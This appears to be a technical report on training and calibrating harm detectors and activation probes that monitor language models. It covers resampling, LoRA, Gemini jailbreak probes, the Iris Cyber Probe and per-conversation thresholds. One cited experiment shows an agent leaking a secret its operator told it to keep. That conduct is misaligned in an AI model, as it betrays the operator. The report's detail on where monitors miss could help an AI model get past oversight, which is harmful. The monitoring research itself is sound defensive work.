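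In 10 of 12 comparisons, resampling lowered the F1 of fine-tuned language models with about 7 billion parameters, though often only slightly. It improved F1 for most of the older methods, including a rise from 32.8% to 53.3% on one dataset for a classifier using GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that large language models can handle class imbalance without resampling.

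But F1 doesn't show whether the ranking has changed. The AUC in this study doesn't either, because it equals the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that the model passes, both calculated from the model's fixed labels. The underlying counts, which can be derived from the reported accuracy, F1 and AUC, are more informative. The table gives them for a dataset whose test set has 93 threats and 499 other texts.

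| Model | Threats caught, plain | Threats caught, resampled | False alarms, plain | False alarms, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 19 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| BERT | 46 | 78 | 16 | 113 |
| Gemma | 47 | 51 | 26 | 43 |
| Llama-2 | 70 | 73 | 9 | 15 |
| Mistral | 75 | 55 | 11 | 9 |

For the first four models, resampling increased both correct detections and false alarms, as lowering the decision threshold would. A lower threshold might therefore have produced GloVe's large gain in F1 without retraining.

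Mistral caught 20 fewer threats with resampling, even though resampling should make a model flag more. Gemma caught 21 fewer on another dataset, with nine false alarms instead of ten. On a third, Mistral caught eight fewer and also raised five more false alarms, a combination that no change of threshold could produce. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, since on the dataset in the table the language models were trained on each threat about 55 times over ten passes. But the study reports one result per setting, so some of these drops could come from random variation between training runs.

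The data may also make the task look easier than it is. All the non-threatening texts came from the "not hate" parts of hate-speech datasets, so hateful texts that aren't threats were missing. Two of the four datasets took their non-threatening texts from a source that supplied no threats, so a model could learn to recognize the source.

### How much of the model to train

Fine-tuning every parameter of a large language model is expensive, so developers often use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*:

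*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

Training changes only *A* and *B*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical LoRA setting trains about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Chu et al. and Nguyen et al. used LoRA, and Mishra et al. used a memory-saving version for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

LoRA may also protect the features of rare classes. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image model CLIP on imbalanced data and introduced LIFT, which trains only a small share of the parameters. The next table gives accuracy in percent from a follow-up, *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025). All the training used a logit-adjusted loss.

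| Parameters trained | ImageNet-LT, common | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT, common | Places-LT, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP as released) | 69.0 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Head only | 77.9 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 47.8 |
| All | 81.3 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 35.0 |
| LoRA and head | 80.4 | 73.9 | 51.4 | 50.9 |
| Small arbitrary subset and head | 80.9 | 72.5 | 51.7 | 50.8 |

Full fine-tuning gave the best accuracy on common classes but made CLIP less accurate on rare ones than before fine-tuning. LoRA kept nearly all the improvement on common classes and also improved accuracy on rare ones. Training an arbitrary subset of the parameters worked almost as well, which suggests that the number of trained parameters matters more than which ones are trained.

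To explain this, Shi and colleagues measured how similar each image's features were to the average for its class. After full fine-tuning, different classes were well separated, but for rare classes the similarities in the training images no longer matched those in the test images. This breaks the assumption behind the base-rate offset, and the correct adjustment for class *j* then also includes

ln[P_train(*z* | *j*) / P_test(*z* | *j*)]

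where *z* stands for the features. This term varies from one image to the next, and estimating it would take many more rare examples than the developer has. An offset calculated from class frequencies leaves it out.

If full fine-tuning reduced a two-class detector's scores for all new harmful messages by a similar amount, a lower threshold might still recover part of the loss. Neither study measured how much an offset tuned on held-out images would recover, so they don't show how much of the damage is permanent.

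The head's initial weights also affected accuracy. With light fine-tuning on ImageNet-LT, accuracy on rare classes was 64.4% when the head started from random weights and 73.4% when it started from CLIP's representation of the class names. A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" may have a similar advantage, because the language model has already learned output weights for both words.

It is unclear whether full fine-tuning does the same damage to a language model with two classes, because none of the three text studies fine-tuned the same model both ways.

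A developer can also penalize large changes in the model's scores during fine-tuning. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard fine-tuned with a penalty for moving the scores of harmless messages away from the original guard's scores. The training data also included 450 additional harmless requests containing words associated with harm. These changes halved the false-positive rate to 4.8% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, but recall on persuasion prompts fell by 13 percentage points. The guard was trained with both changes at once, so it's unclear which one helped.

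### Finding more harmful examples

Reweighting or repeating examples can't add kinds of harm that are missing from the training data. This is a problem even in a nearly balanced dataset such as Llama Guard's, where only 89 of 13,997 prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, compared with 3,915 about criminal planning. Giving those 89 prompts 40 times the weight would not teach the model how other people express the same danger.

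At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers who label random messages read about 10,000 for each harmful one they find. *Active learning* finds harmful messages much faster. The current detector selects the messages that people label next, then the developer retrains the detector and repeats the process. Suppose the highest-scoring 0.1% of traffic contains half of all harmful messages. Reviewers who label only this part will find one harmful message in every 20. The other 19 are also useful, because they teach the detector to pass harmless messages that resemble harmful ones.

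Chu and colleagues used two existing moderation tools to select prompts for people to label. They selected 930 of 21,012 chatbot prompts, and 48 of these were harmful. They also selected 2,009 of about 76,000 bulletin-board posts, and 621 of these were harmful.

This kind of selection can only find harm that the current tools score highly. The original Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 harmful test prompts, and about 69% of the missed prompts used a style of rhetorical question common in Taiwanese internet slang. A developer who relied on it to select messages would collect few examples of this style, its main weakness. Reviewers should therefore also label some randomly chosen messages and follow up on user reports. The random sample is also needed to set the threshold, because selection changes which messages appear within each class.

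Synthetic examples are another option. Chu and colleagues took 882 harmless chatbot prompts and had a language model with its safety training removed write three harmful variants of each. Human annotators kept 633 of the 2,646 results. Each variant resembles a harmless prompt, so a guard model can't tell the two apart by topic alone.

The benefit was small in the test. With the synthetic prompts, the balanced guard raised five false alarms instead of nine and caught 128 harmful prompts instead of 130, while the area under the precision-recall curve barely changed. It is unclear how much of this difference came from balancing, because keeping the classes balanced also meant doubling the number of harmless training prompts.

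Developers should count how many distinct prompts their examples come from. The 1,535 harmful responses in Mishra and colleagues' dataset came from only 509 prompts. A detector probably learns less from several models' answers to the same request than from answers to different requests.

### A controlled comparison for guard models

A developer could use data like TWGuard's to test whether class proportions affect a guard's features. This would require three training schemes:

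| Scheme | Distinct harmful prompts | Distinct harmless prompts | Harmful share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1,168 | 15,099 | 7.18% |
| Repeated | 1,168 | 15,099 | 50% |
| Reduced | 1,168 | 1,168 | 50% |

Every run would start from the same guard and receive the same number of updates. The natural and repeated schemes would then differ only in how often each class appears in training, and the repeated and reduced schemes only in the variety of harmless prompts. With 508 updates in batches of 32, the repeated scheme would use each harmful prompt about seven times. Running each scheme with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, from five random starting points, would take 30 runs. This is feasible because Chu and colleagues trained their guard on a single GPU.

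The test set would have to be much larger than TWGuard's, with perhaps 100,000 harmless messages from real traffic and 1,000 harmful ones. A recall of 50% would then have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The harmful messages should come from sources not used in training, so that memorizing a source doesn't help.

If the natural scheme gives higher recall than the repeated one at the same false-positive rate, the developer can use the freeze-and-refit test to check whether the advantage comes from the features. If the advantage appears with full fine-tuning but not with LoRA, developers who use LoRA can balance their data without much risk. If the natural and repeated schemes do equally well and beat the reduced one, the developer should keep the harmless examples and worry less about proportions. If all three have the same recall, the reduced set is the best choice because it needs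 far fewer labels.

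## Fitting a probe on frozen activations

Balancing a probe's training data can make the probe worse, but it cannot damage the monitored model's features, because fitting a probe leaves that model unchanged. Every way of sampling or weighting the data uses the same stored activations, so trying several takes little compute.

### How balancing can tilt a probe

Balancing the data changes the constant in a linear probe's score, which adjusting the threshold can correct. If harmful and harmless messages are spread out differently, balancing also changes how the probe weights the features, and therefore how it ranks the messages.

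Suppose a probe uses two independent, normally distributed features, and harmful messages average 4 units higher on both. The standard deviations are 1 and 2 for harmless messages, but 2 and 1 for harmful ones. A probe fitted by least squares weights each feature in proportion to the difference in means divided by the average variance within the classes. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, almost all of that average comes from harmless messages, so feature 1 gets four times the weight of feature 2. With balanced data, the two features get equal weight.

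At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probe fitted at the natural base rate catches 78% of harmful messages, while the balanced probe catches 69%. Balancing lowers recall because it gives more weight to the feature on which harmless messages vary most, and at a strict threshold the false positives come from the most extreme harmless messages. Refitting the probe can recover the lost recall, which changing the threshold can't do at the same false-positive rate.

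### Imbalance within a class

Suppose 90% of the harmful messages in a training set mention hacking tools, but only 5% of the harmless ones do. Without other information about a message, a mention of hacking tools multiplies the odds that it is harmful by 18. A probe that learns this association will wrongly flag many messages from security engineers, who routinely mention such tools in harmless messages.

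This is an imbalance between *groups* within a class, separate from the imbalance between harmful and harmless messages. A change in the base rate shifts every logit by the same amount. Removing the effect of the hacking tools means shifting the logits of messages that mention them by ln(18), or about 2.9, relative to the rest. Moving a single threshold can't do that, but refitting the head might.

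Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on several datasets, including Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A normally trained network was 73.8% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, its worst accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on gray backgrounds. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its head weighted the background too heavily.

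They then discarded the head and fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features, using held-out images with equal numbers from every group. Kang and colleagues had also retrained the head, but they balanced classes instead of groups and reused the training data. The table compares the new method with *group DRO*, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Each cell gives the accuracy on the worst group, then the average accuracy, both in percent.

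| Dataset | Task | Plain training | Group DRO | Plain training, then retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences are related | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

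CivilComments is the dataset closest to harm detection. Its groups combine the toxicity label with whether a comment mentions, for example, women or Muslims. Retraining the head of a fine-tuned BERT model matched group DRO's worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy fell by about five points.

Some of these gains may come from a threshold shift, because making the groups equal in size can also make the classes equal in size. In CelebA, 15% of the people are blond, and the smallest group is blond men. Raising the blond share to 50% should add about 1.7 to every logit, which by itself would classify more blond men as blond.

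A threshold shift can't explain the whole gain on Waterbirds. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated that experiment and reported accuracy for every group. It rose from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water. Moving the threshold alone toward one kind of bird would have lowered accuracy on the other.

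### Does group DRO learn better features?

Group DRO changes both the features and the head, so its higher worst-group accuracy could come from either. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separated the two by freezing the features and refitting the head. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with plain training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted both heads on the same group-balanced data, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%, so nearly all of group DRO's advantage had come from its head.

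They ran the same test on four image datasets and two text datasets, and included networks trained with class weights or group weights. After they refitted the heads, none of these methods beat plain training by more than one or two percentage points. The best group DRO models also gained little from a new head, which suggests their heads were already close to optimal. These results support using plain training to learn the features, though none of the datasets had a class as rare as 1 in 10,000.

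The choice of pretrained model mattered more. A ResNet-50 network pretrained on ordinary photographs reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with only a new head, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. For a larger network, ConvNext Large, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. These head-only results are the closest parallel to a probe on an unchanged language model. But the larger network's pretraining data already included many of the same kinds of birds, so its result may not hold for a harm that a language model has rarely encountered.

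### When the needed features are missing or mixed

Plain training can also lose useful features. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied a case with a *core* feature, which really determines the label, and a *spurious* one, which predicts it only in the training data. The label matches the core feature except for noise with variance *η*²_core, and the spurious feature matches the label except for noise with variance *η*²_spu. The share of the weight that the best-fitting model puts on the core feature is then

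*α* = *η*²_spu / (*η*²_core + *η*²_spu)

If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, *α* is only 20%. A new head can recover the core signal by multiplying the mixed feature by five, but this also magnifies the irrelevant part.

Ye and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer linear network, refitting the head works well after long training if the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise. In the reverse case, the error can be many times the minimum.

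They tested this by changing some of the labels on Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the true label in 5% of the training images. With clean labels, fine-tuning the pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points, measured after fitting a new head. With 10% of the labels wrong, fine-tuning lowered it by 5.5 points. On CelebA, wrong labels reduced the gain from 2.5 points to 0.5.

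To fix this, they freeze some of the pretrained features, chosen without using the labels, and train the rest. With 10% wrong labels, freezing a quarter of the features gave worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, against 87.6% for plain fine-tuning. Freezing all the features gave 93.1%.

Reviewers often disagree about what counts as harmful, while a jailbreak template or the source of a message may predict the label almost perfectly. *Freeze then Train* is therefore a stronger objection to fine-tuning a guard model than to fitting a probe, because a probe keeps all the original features. But the formula for *α* still applies to the probe's weights, so the probe's training data should include harmless messages that use the templates and harmful ones that don't.

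Le and colleagues raised a different objection using photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign images in their dataset show a colored patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. They refitted the head on 240 images, half of them malignant, with patches in half the images of each class. They added the patches to the malignant images digitally.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
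|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose in both malignant groups and fell in both benign ones, as it would after lowering the threshold for malignancy. The malignant share had risen from 12% in the original training data to 50%, which should add about 2 to every logit. For images without a patch, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. It rose much more for images with a patch, but only the patches in malignant images were digital, so the new head may have learned to detect the editing. The experiment needed a comparison with the old head at a lower threshold.

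Le and colleagues are mainly concerned that the new head still relies on some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Refitting removed many neurons that responded only to patches. The evidence comes from heat maps of selected images, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

A linear head can sometimes cancel the unwanted part of a mixed neuron by subtracting another neuron that responds only to patches. But the refitting method penalizes nonzero weights, and on this dataset it set 96% of the weights to zero, so it may have discarded the neurons needed for this cancellation. A developer fitting a probe with few examples could make the same mistake.

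### The Iris Cyber Probe

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, for a language model called Beam. The probe, which is separate from the Iris harm detector, has about 350,000 parameters and computes a score at every token from the activations at one of Beam's layers. A small recurrent network within it carries information forward from earlier tokens.

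The training data are recorded conversations, or *traces*, in which an AI agent answers and often uses tools. A language model divided each trace into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labeled each chunk. About 22% of the roughly one million labeled training chunks were harmful. Two kinds of weighting affect how much each part of the data counts.

*Class weighting* gives harmful and benign chunks the same total influence, so each harmful chunk counts roughly 3.5 times as much as a benign one. By Bayes' rule, this should add about 1.2 to the logits. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds after fitting the probe, which would cancel a constant shift. They did not test other class weights, so we don't know whether this weighting also improved or worsened the probe's ranking.

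*Token weighting* deals with a different problem, which is that most tokens in a harmful chunk look harmless by themselves. If *s_t* is the logit at token *t*, that token's share of the chunk's loss is

*α_t* = e^(*s_t*/*η*) / Σ e^(*s_j*/*η*)

where the sum covers all the tokens in the chunk. The probe uses *η* = 0.1, so a token with a logit 0.5 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight. In a harmful chunk, training therefore mostly raises the scores that are already highest. In a benign chunk, it mostly lowers the score most likely to cause a false alarm. The method is adapted from Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's system for detecting jailbreaks.

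Token weighting applies the same rule to both classes, so it doesn't correct for the rarity of harmful examples. It changes which tokens the probe learns from, which adjusting the decision threshold can't do.

Alfano and colleagues chose separate thresholds for requests and for the model's assistance, then shifted both together until the probe flagged at most 5% of benign validation traces. They did the same for text monitors, which are language models that read the conversation and score each chunk. The table compares the probe with one of these monitors, Kimi K3, on the test set, at the 5% limit and at a stricter 1% limit.

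| | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Benign chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful traces caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Benign traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The main comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more benign chunks. It still ranked chunks clearly better than Kimi K3 did. On a measure of the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781.

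For an operator who only needs to know which conversations to review, the probe's accuracy helps little at the 5% setting but adds about 15 points of recall at the 1% setting. The probe had another advantage because its training labels came from the same labeling process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. On a separate set of short requests, all three text monitors in the study scored slightly higher than the probe on the same measure.

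More detailed labels helped the probe find harm within a trace. In a matched comparison, probes scored 0.900 on requests when trained with chunk labels and 0.641 when trained with one label per trace. For identifying harmful traces, however, whole-trace labels were slightly better, at 0.958 against 0.947. The labels should therefore match the decision the operator wants to make.

The source of the training examples also mattered. A probe trained only on synthetic attacks and conversations scored 0.698 on chunks from real deployment and outside vendors. Training on about the same number of chunks from a mixture of all the sources raised this score to 0.836 and lowered the score on synthetic data by only 0.007. The two training sets may have had different class proportions, but adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change this score. Developers would probably gain more from varied examples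 than from adjusting class weights.

### How Google chose its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues used far less data for their Gemini probes. They list 3,175 training examples, about 62% of them attacks, and they trained with an unweighted loss. Every training step used all the examples, so every step included attacks. They trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest error on validation data.

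They weighted the types of error differently only when choosing the threshold and the best copy. In the error they minimized, the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, the share of attacks missed a weight of 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2.

The weights apply to rates, and harmless messages are far more common than attacks, so the heavier weight on false alarms doesn't mean that Google considers one false alarm worse than one miss. If 1 in 10,000 messages is an attack, weighting the false-alarm rate 10 to 1 over the miss rate makes one missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. That base rate is only an illustration, since Kramár and colleagues don't derive their weights from one.

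An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which implies a cost ratio of about 200 to 1. With the earlier weights, the design they eventually selected had a false-positive rate of 0.2% on ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With the later weights, those figures were 0.7% and 8.6%. They changed the weights because the earlier version missed too many attacks. Doing so did not require changing Gemini's features or the training loss, although they may have selected a different copy of the probe.

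Choosing the best of 100 copies reduced the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical copy. The choice of design mattered much more. A typical linear probe that averages over all tokens had an error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for a typical copy of the best design.

Averaging failed on very long prompts, where a short harmful request can be lost among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The linear probe missed 99% of such attacks. The selected design, which computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, missed only 3% without any long prompts in its training data. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token across the whole prompt, missed 88%. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced this to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Rebalancing the classes would not have addressed this problem,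 because the long attacks differed from training examples of the same class.

### Probes trained without labels

All these probes use labeled examples, so the developer knows the class proportions and can correct for them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes that don't use labels for the task. Such probes could be useful when people can't reliably judge the answers.

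One such method pairs each example with a question, such as whether a series of computer commands is suspicious, and gives it to the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Most of the difference between the two sets of activations comes from the added word, so the method subtracts each set's average from the activations in that set. It then looks for a direction that separates true answers from false ones, such as the one along which the remaining differences vary most.

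This works best with balanced data. If nearly all the commands are safe, "No" is nearly always the true answer, so subtracting the averages also removes most of the information about truth. Suppose truth contributes +1 to the difference for a malicious example and −1 for a safe one. If a share *π* of the examples is malicious, the variance of this contribution is 4*π*(1 − *π*), which is 1 when the data are balanced, 0.04 when 1% of the examples are malicious and 0.0004 when 1 in 10,000 are. The contribution of something irrelevant, such as the length of the commands, could easily vary more.

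Canavan and colleagues tested several methods with training sets of commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With the 99% or 100% safe sets, only one method had a ROC AUC above 0.75. It was a probe trained only on a much easier task, using labels for whether statements about which number is larger are true. It scored 0.87 using Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 using Llama 3.1 8B, for which an unsupervised probe trained on balanced commands reached 0.75. These are differences in ranking, so a base-rate offset can't remove them.

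The results on math solutions were less consistent. Compared with training on balanced data, two unsupervised probes did worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well or better when all were wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, and the variance calculation doesn't explain it. They suggest using a model's rough initial guesses as labels to rebalance the data, but did not test the idea. If the guesses follow an irrelevant feature, rebalancing on them could make the problem worse.

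## Setting and checking the threshold on deployment traffic

A threshold calculated from costs is only as good as the detector's probabilities and the assumed base rate. An operator can avoid relying on either by running the trained detector on harmless traffic and choosing a threshold that only a small share of it exceeds, such as 0.1%. This is a *quantile threshold*, and setting one takes four steps:

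1. Choose the unit to count, such as a message, a conversation or a user.
2. Collect harmless units from deployment traffic, leaving out anything used in training.
3. Score them and set the threshold near the chosen quantile.
4. Measure the false-positive rate on a second harmless sample, and recall on separate harmful cases.

A threshold set for a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, gives an example in which scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless cases and 2 for harmful ones. The threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is always 1.65. The threshold that minimizes total errors is 1 when the classes are equally common, but it falls to 0.65 when harmful cases are twice as common as harmless ones,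 which raises the false-positive rate from 16% to 26%.

### Message, conversation or user

The operator should count in units that match the action a flag triggers. If a flag withholds one answer, the unit is a message. If it stops an AI agent or suspends an account, the unit is a whole task or user, because one false alarm among a task's or user's messages is enough to trigger the action.

If each of *n* harmless messages has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false-alarm rate per case becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten cases. Even at 0.1% per message, about 2% of harmless 20-message conversations would trigger at least one false alarm, as would 63% of harmless users who send 1,000 messages.

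Real false alarms tend to cluster because one user, such as a crime novelist, may trigger the detector repeatedly. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how much this helps. In the experiments, an AI agent holds a secret its operator has told it not to share, and a second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. A linear probe reads the first agent's activations before each *call* (each time the model produces a reply or an action).

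Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, in which nobody asked for the secret or the agent worked alone. On test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%). In episodes where the agent never leaked, the probe flagged 5.5% of calls. But those episodes had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of the episodes contained at least one flag. If the flags had been independent, about 69% would have, so the clustering of flags within episodes reduced the share of episodes flagged only a little.

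Flagging 5.5% of calls may be a manageable workload if each flag sends the call to a reviewer, but if a flag stops the agent, most of the harmless episodes would end early. With the same probe and features, a stricter threshold, chosen so that about one harmless episode in 20 contained a flag, caught 10 of the 38 leaks (26%). Raghav suggests using both thresholds, the lenient one to send calls for a further check and the strict one to stop the agent.

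To set a threshold per conversation, an operator can take the highest score in each harmless conversation and set the threshold at the chosen quantile of those maximums. This accounts for clustering without a formula. The sampled conversations need to be about as long as real ones, since longer conversations give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The same method works for a detector with several categories of harm if a flag in any category triggers the action, but the operator first has to put the categories' scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting each category's provisional threshold from its scores.

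### How many harmless cases the threshold needs

Setting the threshold so that exactly 100 of 100,000 harmless messages exceed it meets a 0.1% false-positive target on that sample. The true false-positive rate will be above 0.1% if the sample happens to contain unusually few messages with high scores.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated this with 1,000 datasets and a target false-positive rate of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had an actual rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

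Their solution belongs to *Neyman-Pearson classification*, which keeps one type of error below a fixed limit and then makes the other as small as possible. The operator chooses a limit *α* for the false-positive rate and a small probability *δ* of exceeding it. Suppose *j* of the *n* harmless scores are above the threshold. The chance that the true rate exceeds *α* is then at most

P(Binomial(*n*, *α*) ≤ *j*)

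This is the probability of seeing *j* or fewer false alarms among *n* harmless cases if the true rate were exactly *α*. The operator uses the largest *j* for which this probability is at most *δ*. The threshold is therefore one of the sorted sample scores, or an *order statistic*. The method works with any detector that produces a score, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

The table applies the rule to a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

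| Harmless cases in the sample | Most that may exceed the threshold | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.040% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 0.067% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% |

With fewer than 2,995 cases, even a threshold set at the highest harmless score can't guarantee the limit. In general, the smallest workable sample is ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*), rounded up. With only 2,995 cases, the threshold will usually be much stricter than necessary, which lowers recall. With 100,000 cases, most of this excess strictness is gone.

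Another guarantee that needs no assumption about the score distribution is far too loose for this purpose. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality to show that a quantile threshold exceeds its target rate by at most

√(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*m*))

where *m* is the number of harmless cases. With 100,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.43 percentage points, so a target of 0.1% guarantees only a rate below 0.53%. The margin wouldn't shrink to 0.1 points until the sample reached about 1.8 million cases. DKW is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, including those near the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is greatest. For a rate near 0.1%, the standard error with 100,000 cases is only 0.01 points.

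The operator can also use the order-statistic rule to limit missed harm by applying it to harmful cases instead of harmless ones. To guarantee at least 95% recall with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 59 held-out harmful cases. With 59 cases, none may score below the threshold, and with 100, at most one may.

Tong and colleagues applied their method this way to data on state-led mass killings, which began in 60 of 6,365 observations. They concluded that a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) could reasonably keep the share of missed onsets below 20%, with 90% confidence, if political scientists accepted false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

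### What can go wrong in the harmless sample

All these guarantees assume that the sample contains independent cases like those the detector will classify. If 100,000 messages come from 2,000 users, and a few of those users cause most of the false alarms, the sample is less informative than 100,000 independent messages would be. Taking one random message from each of 100,000 users avoids the problem, though it gives heavy users less weight than they have in the traffic.

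The sample must also exclude the training data, because a detector usually gives harmless cases lower scores if it was trained on them. When Raghav set the per-episode threshold using training episodes, the detector flagged 29% of harmless test episodes instead of about 5%.

New kinds of harmless text can have an even larger effect. Chen and colleagues trained detectors only on safe data, so the detectors flag anything unusual. When the team added harmless text from two sources missing from the training data, the false-positive rate on harmless data ranged from 12% to 92%, depending on the language model. Adjusting the scores using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data reduced the rate to at most 4.1%. These detectors are probably more sensitive to novelty than ones trained on both classes, but any threshold set on old or public data could have a similar problem.

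A sample of ordinary traffic will contain some harmful messages. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 10. If all of them score highly, they take up 10 of the 83 places above the threshold, so the threshold is set slightly higher than it needs to be. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the sample will contain about 100 harmful messages. Only 83 messages may exceed the threshold, so even a perfect detector would catch at most about 83% of the harmful ones.

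*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) describes a correction for mislabeled data that results in a less strict threshold. If the detector is good, reviewers can also fix most of the problem by reading the few hundred messages with the highest scores and removing the harmful ones. They don't need to read the other 99,000 or more, because a harmful message with a low score barely affects the threshold.

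Tied scores can also push the system over its limit. Suppose a detector rounds its scores to two decimals, and among 100,000 harmless messages, 60 score 1.00 and another 400 score 0.99. For a limit of 0.1%, or 100 messages, the rule sets the threshold at 0.99. The system flags 60 messages if it flags only scores above 0.99, but 460 if it also flags scores equal to 0.99, which is more than four times the limit.

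Gao shows that the guarantee still holds with ties as long as the system uses the strict comparison. An audit of Gao's experiments found that earlier records used the non-strict comparison, though this had not changed any test decision. The strict comparison can leave part of the false-alarm allowance unused. In the example, the operator could accept 83 false alarms but gets only 60. Storing unrounded logits usually avoids this, but it can't help much when a language model states its confidence as one of a few round numbers.

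### Measuring the two error rates

The operator needs a second sample of harmless cases to check the threshold, because they chose how many cases in the first sample would exceed it. If the detector flags 50 of 100,000 new harmless cases, the estimated false-positive rate is 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.037% to 0.066%. If it flags none of 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day at 10 million messages a day.

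Recall is harder to measure because harmful cases are scarce. If the detector catches 95 of 100, its true recall could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If it catches 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 93.5% to 96.3%. Both ranges assume the cases are independent, so the operator learns much less from 100 variations on five jailbreak templates than from 100 unrelated requests.

When harmful messages are rare, checking recall by reading a random sample of the messages that the detector passed takes a lot of reading. Suppose 10 million messages include 1,000 harmful ones and the detector catches 950. If reviewers read 10,000 of the unflagged messages and find nothing harmful, they can conclude that at most about 0.03% of the unflagged traffic is harmful. That could still be 3,000 messages, which would put recall as low as 24%. Reviewers would have to read hundreds of thousands of messages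 or more to confirm a recall near 95%.

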